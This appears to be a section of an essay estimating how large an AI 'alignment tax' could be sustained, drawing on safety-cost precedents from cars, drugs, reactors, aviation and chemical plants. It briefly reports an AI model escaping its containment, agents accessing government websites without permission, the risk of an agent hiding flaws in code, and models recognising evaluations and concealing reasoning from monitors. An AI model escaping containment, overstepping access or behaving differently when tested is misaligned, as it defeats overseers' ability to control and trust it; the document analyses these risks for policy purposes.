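Customers who can't easily do without the product therefore pay most of the cost, and the industry hardly shrinks. If customers can easily do without it, firms bear most of the cost at first. If that leaves them too little profit to replace their equipment, some firms leave, and the price rises until the rest make enough to stay in business. In the long run customers usually pay nearly all of the cost, so an industry's survival depends mainly on how many of them keep buying.

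A firm that bears the $10 alone, as when it voluntarily adopts an expensive safety measure, is much worse off because its customers can go to a rival whose costs haven't changed. In a perfectly competitive market, it can't raise its price at all. With only a few firms in the market, it can recover a little of the cost. In a standard textbook model with four similar firms, the price rises by $8 if all four face the extra $10, but by only $2 if one of them does. That firm earns $8 less on each sale and also loses customers.

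*Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks* (Muehlegger and Sweeney, 2022) found a similar contrast among American oil refineries. The fracking boom made crude oil much cheaper for some refineries than for others, which let the researchers separate the effect of a refinery's own costs from that of its rivals' costs. According to NBER's *Fracking, Oil Prices, and the Pass-Through of Input Costs* (2018), which summarises an earlier version of the paper, refineries could pass on little of a cost they alone faced, but slightly more than all of a cost the whole industry shared.

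Other industries pass on less. Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker (2020) studied several American manufacturing industries and found that customers paid about 70% of changes in energy costs in the short to medium run. NHTSA assumes in its estimates for cars that buyers pay the full cost. If carmakers had recovered only 70%, buyers would have paid about $1,120 of the $1,604 that federal standards added to the cost of a 2019 car. Buyers probably pay closer to the full amount than to 70% for equipment that carmakers have installed for decades.

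### Customers who can't leave

American electricity companies with regulated prices are the extreme case. A state commission typically sets prices to cover the company's running costs, wear on its equipment, and a return on its investment. Suppose a nuclear regulator orders $200 million of safety equipment that will last 20 years, and the commission allows a 10% return. In the first year, customers pay $10 million for wear and $20 million for the return. They can use less electricity, but they can't switch to a cheaper company.

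Such a company may even profit from a safety rule. If its investors would have accepted 8%, the 10% return makes the new equipment a good investment. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that this gives a regulated company a reason to invest too much. It also gives the company less reason to resist an expensive rule or look for a cheaper way to comply, which may have contributed to the rising cost of reactors.

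Even a monopoly can bear a safety cost only if its price regulator lets customers pay for it, and regulators did not always agree. In the 1980s, state commissions refused to let companies charge customers for billions of dollars of nuclear construction that the commissions considered wasteful or unnecessary. New Hampshire also barred its main electricity company from charging for the Seabrook reactor before it was running, and the company went bankrupt in 1988 while it waited for a licence.

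### When does cheating pay?

A firm that cares only about profit will comply with a rule when:

chance of getting caught × penalty > what cheating saves

If cheating saves a firm $1 million and the firm has a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to deter it. Most firms have other reasons to comply, including employees who don't want to break the law, but enforcement has to be this strong if those reasons fail.

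Volkswagen's emissions fraud concerned pollution rather than crash safety, but its costs are unusually well documented. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says the company sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software designed to cheat on emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected a test, and turned some of them down or off on the road.

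Volkswagen had rejected a system that cleans the exhaust with a urea solution. Blitz Quotidiano, citing German newspapers, puts the cost at €300 per car, and carsales puts it at around $400. Both figures come from unnamed insiders. At $400 per car, rejecting the system would have saved Volkswagen about $236 million on its American cars. The true gain was probably larger, since Volkswagen might have sold far fewer diesels if they had cost more or performed worse.

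Volkswagen had reason to expect tiny penalties. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *Taking stock of the VW settlement agreement* lists earlier cases in which carmakers paid between $96 and $292 per vehicle, although the legal maximum had reached $37,500. According to Autocar Pro, Volkswagen said it was told before it confessed in 2015 that the highest previous fine was about $91 per vehicle. A fine of $91 can't deter a firm from saving $400, even if it is certain to get caught.

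In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to buy back or repair cars, compensate their owners, reduce pollution and promote electric vehicles. It also agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The total is up to $19 billion, or about $32,000 per affected car in the United States. Had Volkswagen foreseen this, cheating to save $400 per car would have made sense only if its chance of getting caught was below about 1.2%. Green Car Reports later put the company's total cost for fines, recalls and buybacks at $30 billion.

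A huge penalty can't fully make up for weak detection. If the chance of getting caught is 1%, a penalty has to exceed $40,000 per car to deter a saving of $400, which is more than many of the cars cost. A smaller company would have gone bankrupt long before it paid $19 billion, and raising a penalty beyond what a firm owns adds no deterrence.

The people who decide to cheat may also pay very little of the penalty. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Dieselskandal* (2026) reports that Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's Audi brand, was to pay the company €4.1 million under a deal covering damage estimated at around €300 million. A German court overturned the deal in October 2026. Autohaus' *VW-Dieselskandal* shows that criminal trials over who was responsible were still under way more than a decade after the fraud became public.

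### Four ways to catch a violation

Volkswagen got away with the fraud for about seven model years, even though the government had to approve the cars' emissions before they went on sale. (For crash safety, carmakers certify their own cars.) The diesel Jetta easily passed the EPA's laboratory tests in 2009. Regulators checked some results afterwards, but also in laboratories, where the software recognised the test.

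Outsiders found Volkswagen's excess emissions by testing cars on the road. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, tested American diesels to show European governments whether diesel could be clean in ordinary driving. Some Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the legal limit. The group told regulators in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted cheating in September 2015.

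The main methods of enforcement differ in what they can find and how soon they can find it.

| Method | What it can detect | When | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale (drugs, aircraft) | Faults that appear in the required tests | Before customers are exposed | Rare harms, and products that behave differently outside the test |
| Self-certification with recall (car safety) | Failures in cars the regulator tests, and defects that owners report | Months or years after sale | Faults in models nobody tests |
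| Inspection (chemical plants, drug trials) | Missing equipment, poor records, visible neglect | At the next visit | Bad judgment, and problems between visits |
| Liability (all five industries) | Harm that a victim can prove and trace to a firm | Often years after the harm | Harm spread thinly over many people, or larger than the firm can pay for |

Approval is the only one of these that can stop a dangerous product before anyone uses it, but it also delays safe ones. It suits products whose failures are deadly and hard to reverse, such as drugs, because withdrawing a drug can't undo the birth defects it has caused. Self-certification is much quicker, and it works well enough for cars because a regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, and a recall can fix the ones already sold.

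Recalls have limits even for cars. ICCT (2025) estimates that, after years of recalls, 16 million vehicles with suspicious emissions are still on the road in Europe and the United Kingdom. The suspicions are based on measurements, and courts have not confirmed them all.

Liability lets victims sue over a danger that no rule anticipated, but it can be slow and uncertain. A large English lawsuit against several carmakers other than Volkswagen alleged about 40 devices that weakened pollution controls. Only about seven allegedly detected that the car was being tested, as Volkswagen's did (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). The claimants said that with the rest, the controls worked well in the test and less well outside it. In July 2026, nearly eleven years after Volkswagen's confession, the court ruled mostly for the carmakers (ntv, *Britische Justiz entscheidet größtenteils zugunsten der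 Autobauern*, 2026).

Regulators can improve detection fairly cheaply by making tests harder to recognise. After the scandal, the EPA and California began screening cars under conditions closer to real driving and found illegal software in larger Audi diesels. A better test raises the chance of getting caught, so a smaller penalty can deter cheating.

### Do forecasts exaggerate the cost?

Firms resist rules because of their expected cost, but cost forecasts are often wrong. In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared government agencies' forecasts with later estimates of the actual cost for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. They counted a forecast as accurate if it was within about 25% of the later figure, and found that the agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated the cost of only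 three.

Who made the forecast matters a great deal. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) summarises ten reviews, including the other three in this table.

| Review | Who made the forecasts | Rules compared | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodges (1997) | Industry | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Harrington and colleagues (2000) | Mostly American agencies | 28 | 14 | 3 |
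| Office of Management and Budget (2005) | American agencies | 40 | 16 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues (2006) | British government | 8 | 5 | 2 |

In 11 of Hodges's 12 cases, the industry's cost forecast was more than double the later figure. Carmakers' early forecasts for airbags and the chemical industry's for REACH were also far too high. The White House budget office's larger review found that agencies' forecasts were much more evenly split between too high and too low, although nine of its cases came from Harrington and colleagues. It therefore seems reasonable to discount an industry's forecast heavily and an agency's only slightly, if at all.

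#### Why the forecasts were too high

Innovation is the best-known reason. Industry once warned that cutting sulphur dioxide would cost as much as $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Power companies could blend in far more low-sulphur coal than engineers had expected, and scrubbers worked better than predicted. Some improvements were very simple. The 1999 working paper of *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* describes a limit on a pesticide residue that officials expected to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers changed their practices and had to destroy only three.

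Delay can make an honest cost forecast look wrong. An industry warns that a rule will be ruinous, the government postpones it, and firms use the extra years to find a cheaper way to comply. People then cite the warning as a false alarm, though the rule might have cost nearly as much as the industry predicted if it had taken effect at once. This may be part of what happened with airbags.

Some rules cost little because firms did not fully comply. OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens cost the steel industry much less than forecast mainly for this reason. Harrington and colleagues found that agencies' estimates of unit cost, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were too low about as often as too high. Agencies overestimated total costs partly because the rules achieved less than predicted, which also meant less protection for the public.

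More recent work supports much of this. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. The most common causes of error were wrong assumptions about what would have happened without the rule and a failure to allow for new technology. Their 2021 working paper, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reports that for nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in a substantially different way than the agency had expected. Only a few of the studies measured a rule's total cost.

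#### Too high most of the time, but right on average?

Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argues that none of this proves that agencies' forecasts are biased. Suppose nine rules out of ten cost $50 million and the tenth costs $550 million, for an average of $100 million. A forecaster who predicts $100 million for every rule is right on average but too high nine times out of ten. When Simpson ran a statistical test on the 18 rules with usable figures, he could not rule out that the forecasts were right on average. But some were far off, with one about a fifth of the later figure and another eleven times the later figure.

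The expensive exceptions matter more as precedents than the typical case does. In nuclear power, construction costs ran far above companies' budgets. On a smaller scale, the rule requiring a third brake light in cars cost about twice what NHTSA had forecast. A government that assumes every cost warning is exaggerated will usually be right, but it will occasionally do serious damage to an industry.

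### Where the costs lasted

Six conditions seem to have helped costly rules last in the five industries. Five industries are too few to show that any one condition is necessary, and each condition has a case that fits it poorly.

1. **Every competitor had to pay.** American airlines strain this condition most. For almost two decades after 1978, large airlines kept paying for stricter rules than commuter carriers had to follow. But the two groups often flew different routes, so they competed less than they might have.

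2. **Customers had no good substitute.** Nuclear power is the hardest case. Households can't easily do without electricity, but the companies that supply them could build coal or gas plants instead of reactors. A cost that fell on every reactor still put reactors at a disadvantage.

3. **The cost grew slowly enough for firms to adjust.** This was true of cars, but the 1962 drug law may have doubled the cost of developing a drug within about a decade. The industry survived with the help of patents and free pricing, though it introduced fewer drugs.

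4. **Somebody could tell who was complying.** OSHA's process safety rule is hard to enforce, yet it has lasted since 1992. It is cheap for most plants, so cheating saves them little, and even weak enforcement may be enough.

5. **The rule was hard to repeal.** The airbag requirement became secure once it was in a statute. But ALARA lasted more than fifty years as an agency's rule, and only now looks likely to go. A rule can apparently survive for a long time without much legal protection if no government wants to remove it.

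6. **The people who used the product hardly noticed the safety measure.** The seat belt interlock failed this test. It applied to every carmaker and was easy to check, but it lasted only fourteen months. Drug approval is the awkward case here. People dying of AIDS in the 1980s noticed the wait for new medicines very much, and in 1988 they protested outside the FDA's headquarters. The agency created faster routes for drugs that treat deadly diseases, but it kept the requirement to prove that they work.

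## How large an alignment tax would these precedents support?

These precedents give fairly good support for an alignment tax of about 6% of a product's price, weaker support for one that doubles the cost of developing a new product, and very little for one that nearly triples it. But these figures measure different things, and AI companies usually discuss safety in weeks of delay, so the figures need to be converted before they can be applied to AI.

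### The five industries side by side

| Industry | Added cost | Compared with | What the figure covers | Delay | What the industry did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 2019 | 6.1% (9.2% with voluntary equipment) | Price of a new car | Attributable to federal standards | Very little | Kept selling cars |
| Reactors under construction in 1979 | 180% | Construction cost of earlier reactors, without interest | All construction costs, whatever the cause | 2.2 times as long to build | Started almost no new plants for 30 years |
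| Drugs, phase 3 trials | About 61% | Development cost without phase 3 | Includes trials that companies would run anyway | About 26 months | Kept developing drugs |
| Drugs, 1960s | About 100% | Development cost, using Britain as a baseline | Attributable, very roughly | Not separated from cost | Introduced fewer drugs |
| Airliner software, strictest level | About 79% | Software with no safety role | All certification work (vendor's estimate) | Not measured | Kept growing |
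| American chemical plants | 0.07% or less on average | Revenue of larger plants | Attributable to one rule (forecast) | Not measured | Kept operating |
| European chemical companies | About 2% | Turnover | All main EU laws, on safety and other matters | Not measured | Kept operating |

Ranking these rows by size would be a mistake. The reactor figure includes bad management and rework, so it doesn't show that nuclear rules cost three times as much as drug rules. The software figure covers only one component of an airliner, and the European chemical figure includes energy taxes.

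Cars and drugs are the fairest comparison, because phase 3 trials also cost about 5.5% of drug companies' sales. The cost of the American chemical rule is measured in a similar way, but it is a forecast for one rule, while the car figure is the total for fifty years of standards.

Two very different industries have absorbed safety costs of around 6% of sales for a long time. The larger drug figures suggest that an industry can also survive a doubling of its development costs, at least if it has patents and can set its own prices.

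### Turning money into months

AI gets cheaper so quickly that a developer can think of a higher cost as a delay. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) track the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They estimate that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year for the past five years. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

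Suppose a safe model costs twice as much to run as an unsafe one with the same score. If costs keep falling at this rate, the safe model will be as cheap in about 99 days as the unsafe one is today. The general formula is:

cost multiple = 13^(delay in years)

To turn a cost into a delay, one runs the formula backwards:

delay in days = 365 × ln(cost multiple) ÷ ln(13)

| Precedent | Cost multiple | Equivalent delay |
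|---|---|---|
| American chemical safety rule | 1.0007 | 2 hours |
| Federal car standards | 1.065 | 9 days |
| All safety equipment on a car | 1.10 | 14 days |
| Phase 3 drug trials | 1.61 | 68 days |
| Strictest airliner software | 1.79 | 83 days |
| Drug rules of the 1960s | 2 | 99 days |
| Reactors after Three Mile Island | 2.8 | 147 days |

(Using the 9.2% figure for cars directly gives about 12 days. But that is a share of the finished car's price, and the same equipment adds 10.1% to the price of a car without it.)

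On this scale, the cost of all the safety measures carmakers have adopted since the 1960s equals two weeks of AI progress, and the increase in reactor costs that accompanied the nuclear industry's collapse equals about five months.

These conversions are very rough. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Costs would take 87 days to fall by the reactor multiple at the faster rate and eight months at the slower one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes other estimates that range from about threefold a year on a mathematics competition to 1,000-fold. At those rates, the same fall would take between eight weeks and ten and a half months.

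The choice of denominator matters just as much. The cost of Phase 3 trials converts to 68 days as a share of development cost but only about 8 days as a share of sales. The conversion may mislead for several reasons, one of which is that the 13-fold figure describes the cost of using a model, not the time it takes to develop a better one.

### The delays of 2026

The formula also converts a delay into a cost. A developer that falls six weeks behind has to spend about 1.34 times as much as its rivals to reach the same score. That extra cost lasts until the developer makes up the lost time, so a single delay can act as a permanent tax if it never catches up.

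| Delay | Length | Status | Cost multiple for a developer that waits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause in training | 11 days | Over | 1.08 |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for capabilities research | 14 days | Adopted as an experiment | 1.10 |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least 6 weeks | Under way | 1.34 |
| Amodei's proposed legal waiting period | 60 to 90 days | Proposed | 1.5 to 1.9 |
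| AI Futures Project's plan | Until 2040 | Proposed | Too long for the formula |

OpenAI paused training after safety failures had occurred. In August it paused some of its most advanced training because an unreleased model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again from 20 September to 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). By then its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without permission (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

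Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model to improve its security and alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model.) Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after it sold shares to the public, so it evidently thought its new shareholders would tolerate the delay.

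Anthropic's six-week delay may have set it back by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. The project's model predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A delay of two to three days corresponds to a cost increase of about 2%, whereas a full six weeks would correspond to 34%, well above the 10% that Leike feared might be prohibitive.

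Part of the delay may also have happened anyway. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training. This is the problem of attributable cost again, and outsiders can't settle it without knowing Anthropic's original schedule. Another reader points out that the six weeks leave out other costs, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

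A waiting period between finishing a model and using it for research slows progress more, day for day, because the company can't use each new model to speed up work on the next one, and the effect accumulates. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they generously assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

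The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes that six more generations of models remain until nobody can stop them, and that all progress halts for 14 days at each one, for a total delay of 84 days. This is higher than the AI Futures Project's total because he deliberately chose generous assumptions. He still considers it hopelessly inadequate and thinks Anthropic should stop unilaterally.

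The AI Futures Project proposes a much longer delay, holding back superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A ten-year delay would correspond to a cost multiple of about 138 billion, which mostly shows that the formula is useless over such a long period.

### Waiting alone and waiting together

Those multiples apply to a developer that waits while its rivals carry on. After a two-year delay, it would pay 169 times as much as they do for the same performance, and no company could survive that for long. If every developer waits, none gains a cost advantage over the others, but they all lose two years of sales from better models.

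Drug companies show how much it matters whether rivals face the same delay. Phase 3 trials keep a drug off the market for about 26 months, and the cost of capital during that time adds roughly 25% to the cost of developing it. A 26-month delay that one AI developer bore alone would convert to a multiple of about 259. Drug companies can tolerate the wait largely because their rivals' drugs have to go through the same trials.

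How long a group of developers can wait therefore depends on how far ahead it is of developers outside the group. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead could bear a multiple of at most 1.9 before a rival caught up. If American law covered every American developer, the limit would depend on their lead over Chinese developers. A six-month lead would allow a multiple of up to 3.6, and a one-year lead would allow up to 13.

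A country with a six-month lead could in theory make its developers bear any of the cost multiples in the table of precedents without falling behind, since even the reactor figure would use up only five months of that lead. In practice it would probably stop imposing costs well before its lead ran out. Any lead used up by one tax would also be unavailable for the next, so a second tax of that size would require a new lead.

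A two-year delay is longer than any lead Amodei describes. Lifland believes making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Amodei is more hopeful about what American companies and lawmakers can do by themselves. He also rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

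Employees of the leading AI companies seem to doubt that anyone will slow down much alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI research together.

### How much would developers actually pay?

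Christiano wants the tax to shrink towards zero as AI grows more powerful, and Leike worries about even 10%. The record of the older industries contradicts them less than it might seem to, because both are mainly concerned with a developer whose competitors can avoid the tax, and few firms in any of the five industries volunteered for a large cost under those conditions. But if "near zero" is meant as the most that a well-enforced rule could make firms absorb, cars and drugs are good evidence against it.

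At the other extreme, a commenter in an online discussion of AI safety guessed that there is about a 50% chance that people will accept a burden equivalent to two years of delay to avoid an existential catastrophe. The commenter stressed that the guess was uncertain and that people could influence the outcome, and cited Google as a precedent because it supposedly accepts running about 10% slower for the sake of security. By the formula above, a 10% slowdown is equivalent to about two weeks of delay. That is a reasonable precedent for a car-sized tax but hardly supports one fifty times as long.

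A better argument for the hopeful view is that competition in AI may be less fierce than the pessimists assume. Even a 5% tax could ruin companies with very thin margins, but a few large companies dominate AI, and some of them have voluntarily accepted delays. Lotz reports that Anthropic has also paused launches of new models. The delays of 2026 suggest that leading developers can spare a few weeks, especially when their main rival has recently lost a similar amount of time.

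These precedents are much weaker evidence for a two-year delay. All the delays companies have accepted are short, and a company can end any of them whenever it likes. A two-year delay would need an arrangement that lasted through changes of government and covered developers in countries that distrust one another. The guess of 50% may be right, since a frightening accident could change what governments will accept, but no cost in the table of precedents comes close to it.

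### Spending the tax on the riskiest tasks

A developer might accept an extremely expensive safeguard if it applied to very few tasks. A forum proposal from July 2026 suggests reserving costly, specialised AI agents for the less than 1% of work that could lead to a catastrophe. The extra money could pay for more checking while the agent works, or for a more thoroughly tested model designed to be transparent.

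If all tasks normally cost the same, the overall tax is:

share of tasks that get the safeguard × (cost multiple − 1)

When one task in a thousand costs 100 times as much as usual, the overall tax is 0.1% × 99, or 9.9%. All the safety equipment in a car adds a similar percentage to its cost. Leike's example of a 1,000% tax on a small research budget uses the same arithmetic.

But the result is very sensitive to the share of tasks that need the safeguard. If that share is 1%, the tax is 99%, and the developer's costs nearly double. Dangerous tasks may also use more computing than average. Advising someone on a recipe takes a model seconds, while running a big software project can take it days. If the riskiest tasks use 5% of a developer's computing, making them 100 times as expensive raises its total costs nearly sixfold.

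Errors in sorting the tasks add to the cost. Suppose a developer has 100,000 tasks, of which 100 are risky, and its filter catches 95% of the risky ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter sends 95 risky tasks and 999 harmless ones to the expensive agent. The tax is then about 108%, compared with 9.9% if the sorting were perfect, and almost all of it is spent on harmless work. The five risky tasks that the filter misses get only ordinary safeguards.

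Aviation regulators already do something similar for software, and the EPA does for chemical plants, though with smaller differences in cost. Their job is easier because a flight-control program or a storage tank keeps the same function for years, while a general-purpose AI model can receive a harmless request and a dangerous one within the same minute.

The proposal would organise the work so that dangerous tasks happen in only a few places. A company gives a few trusted people access to its bank account and makes everyone else submit a request, so it doesn't have to guess which employee might empty the account. A developer could restrict access to the systems that control its model weights or training runs in the same way. Ordinary agents then couldn't do certain kinds of damage, however badly the filter performed.

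Using expensive agents only for the tasks that matter most is probably the most promising way to make a large tax affordable, but it helps least where competition is strongest. The proposal lists developing frontier models among those tasks. Developers increasingly use AI for that work, and it may take up a large share of their internal computing. Making it 100 times as expensive would slow them down considerably, so they would again need some assurance that their rivals were doing the same. Leaving everything else to cheap agents would also be unsafe if their training had made them untrustworthy, since an agent that wanted to cause harm could hide a flaw in routine code that a more important system later used.

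## Where does the comparison with AI fail?

Converting a safety cost into weeks of delay assumes that a safe AI system is the same product at a higher price. A car with airbags still gets its owner to work, but a safe AI system may be unable to do some of what customers want, however much they pay. Most of the other differences between AI and the older industries make a large alignment tax harder to sustain than the precedents suggest, though a few make it easier.

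### When the safe version does less

Some researchers want AI systems that answer questions but take no actions, because a system that only gives advice has fewer ways to do harm. Suppose an AI agent can complete a software job for $10 of computing. An answer-only system gives equally good advice for $5, but a programmer paid $60 an hour then spends four hours carrying it out. The job now costs $245, so the tax is 2,350%, far more than any cost in the five industries.

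The penalty shrinks quickly if the system may act under supervision. If the agent does the work and somebody spends five minutes approving the risky steps, the job costs $15 and the tax is 50%, which is within the range that drug companies have borne. (Five minutes is probably optimistic for an agent that has just written thousands of lines of code.)

American governments have occasionally imposed a capability penalty on purpose. The seat belt interlock lasted fourteen months. Congress introduced a national speed limit of 55 mph in 1974 to save fuel, kept it partly because road deaths had fallen, and repealed it in 1995, when many drivers were ignoring it. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban is still in force.

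An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the FAA arranged for about eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months, and roughly a quarter of the residents surveyed said they couldn't learn to live with them. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency objected to the booms rather than to speed itself. It banned supersonic flight over land because nobody could reliably control a boom or work out how much boom noise people should have to accept.

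Concorde cruised at about 1,350 mph, compared with roughly 550 mph for an ordinary airliner. Ignoring take-off and landing, it could cover the 2,475 miles from New York to Los Angeles in 1.8 hours instead of 4.5. But few people would have made the faster trip even without the ban. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner two years before the ban, and only British Airways and Air France bought Concordes, which burned several times as much fuel per passenger as other planes. The ban therefore caused a much smaller loss than the difference in speed suggests.

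It also barely appears in the official accounts. In its summary of costs and benefits, the FAA estimates the savings from ending the ban at $2.4 million, all from processing fewer special permits, and gives no figure for the value of faster travel.

On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. The deadline was 3 December 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, but the agency didn't publish its proposal until 2 July 2026. The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the sonic boom, which could raise air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom raised it by about 2. Pilots could comply by flying at an altitude and speed at which the atmosphere bends the shock wave away from the ground, as the company Boom Supersonic demonstrated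 in February 2025. This works only at modest supersonic speeds, so much of the capability lost to the ban would not return.

Comments were due by 17 August (Knobbe Martens, *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon*, 2026), and the FAA does not appear to have issued a final rule since. Supersonic airliners would also need noise standards for take-off and landing, which the FAA plans to set separately. The order gives it until June 2027 to finish.

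The supersonic ban has restricted what aircraft can do for 53 years, but its politics were unusually easy. Everyone under the flight path heard the booms, and there were few supersonic passengers yet to oppose the ban. A rule limiting AI to answering questions would take agents away from people who already use them, which makes it more like the interlock or the 55 mph limit. The supersonic ban is a better precedent for forbidding a kind of AI that nobody has built yet.

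### Falling further behind

AI developers use their models to build the next ones, so a developer that gives up capability for safety may also improve more slowly afterward. Carmakers don't have this problem, because making a car safer doesn't make the company worse at designing next year's model.

The best evidence on how much this matters is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

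*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. The results may not apply to messier work, and outsiders can't check the conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

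Anthropic's public account was more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in August that the speed-up was still less than twofold, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same document.

A safety measure that slows an AI developer's research can put it further behind its rivals every year, whereas a carmaker that alone bears a 6.5% cost is still only 6.5% more expensive than its rivals ten years later. Suppose a developer stops using AI in its research and loses four-fifths of the speed AI had added. On METR's central estimate, a rival that keeps using AI would gain nearly ten months on it every year, measured in progress at the pace before AI. METR's range runs from about one month a year to about eighteen. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months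 apart, so on the central estimate even the leader would lose its advantage within a year.

The gap would widen even faster if AI's help kept growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) If the rival doubled its pace every year from now on, it would be about 1.7 years ahead after one year and more than six years ahead after two.

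Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year, but her model of research also suggests that moderate safeguards would slow progress less than one might fear. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. In her model, AI progress comes from more computing and from better algorithms, which researchers find through their own labour and experiments that also require computing. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the labour multiplies the speed of the search for algorithms by the square root of two, a gain of only about 41%. She therefore estimates that AI must have multiplied researchers' labour roughly tenfold to double the overall pace.

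By the same arithmetic, a safeguard that halved researchers' effective labour would at first slow overall progress by a little under a quarter, and one that removed a tenth of it would slow progress by about 4%. Even if a developer couldn't do without its research agents, it could probably tolerate the slowdown from having people check their work.

Compounding is mainly an argument against one developer bearing the tax alone. If every developer gave up the same help from AI, none would fall behind the others, and slower progress might be the purpose of the rule. Enforcing it would require knowing who was complying, but companies do this work in private. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

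### Tests that a model can recognise

A crash test comes close to measuring the harm that regulators want to prevent. Testing whether an AI model has aims its developer didn't intend is much less direct. Researchers can observe how the model behaves in the test, but they want to know how it would behave if it had a real opportunity to do harm.

Monitoring AI models is getting harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models more often solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. These models can also better control what their written reasoning reveals when testers ask them to. In one test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the technical paper behind these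 results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

Volkswagen's diesel cars also had software that detected emissions tests, but the company's engineers wrote it deliberately, and the threat of prison might have deterred them. An AI model could learn to behave better when observed without anyone intending it to, so punishing people would do less to prevent this behaviour.

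Even an honest test can't rule out rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 tests in a row, then by the usual statistical rule its true failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. At a billion requests a day, that would still allow 300,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is in doubt.

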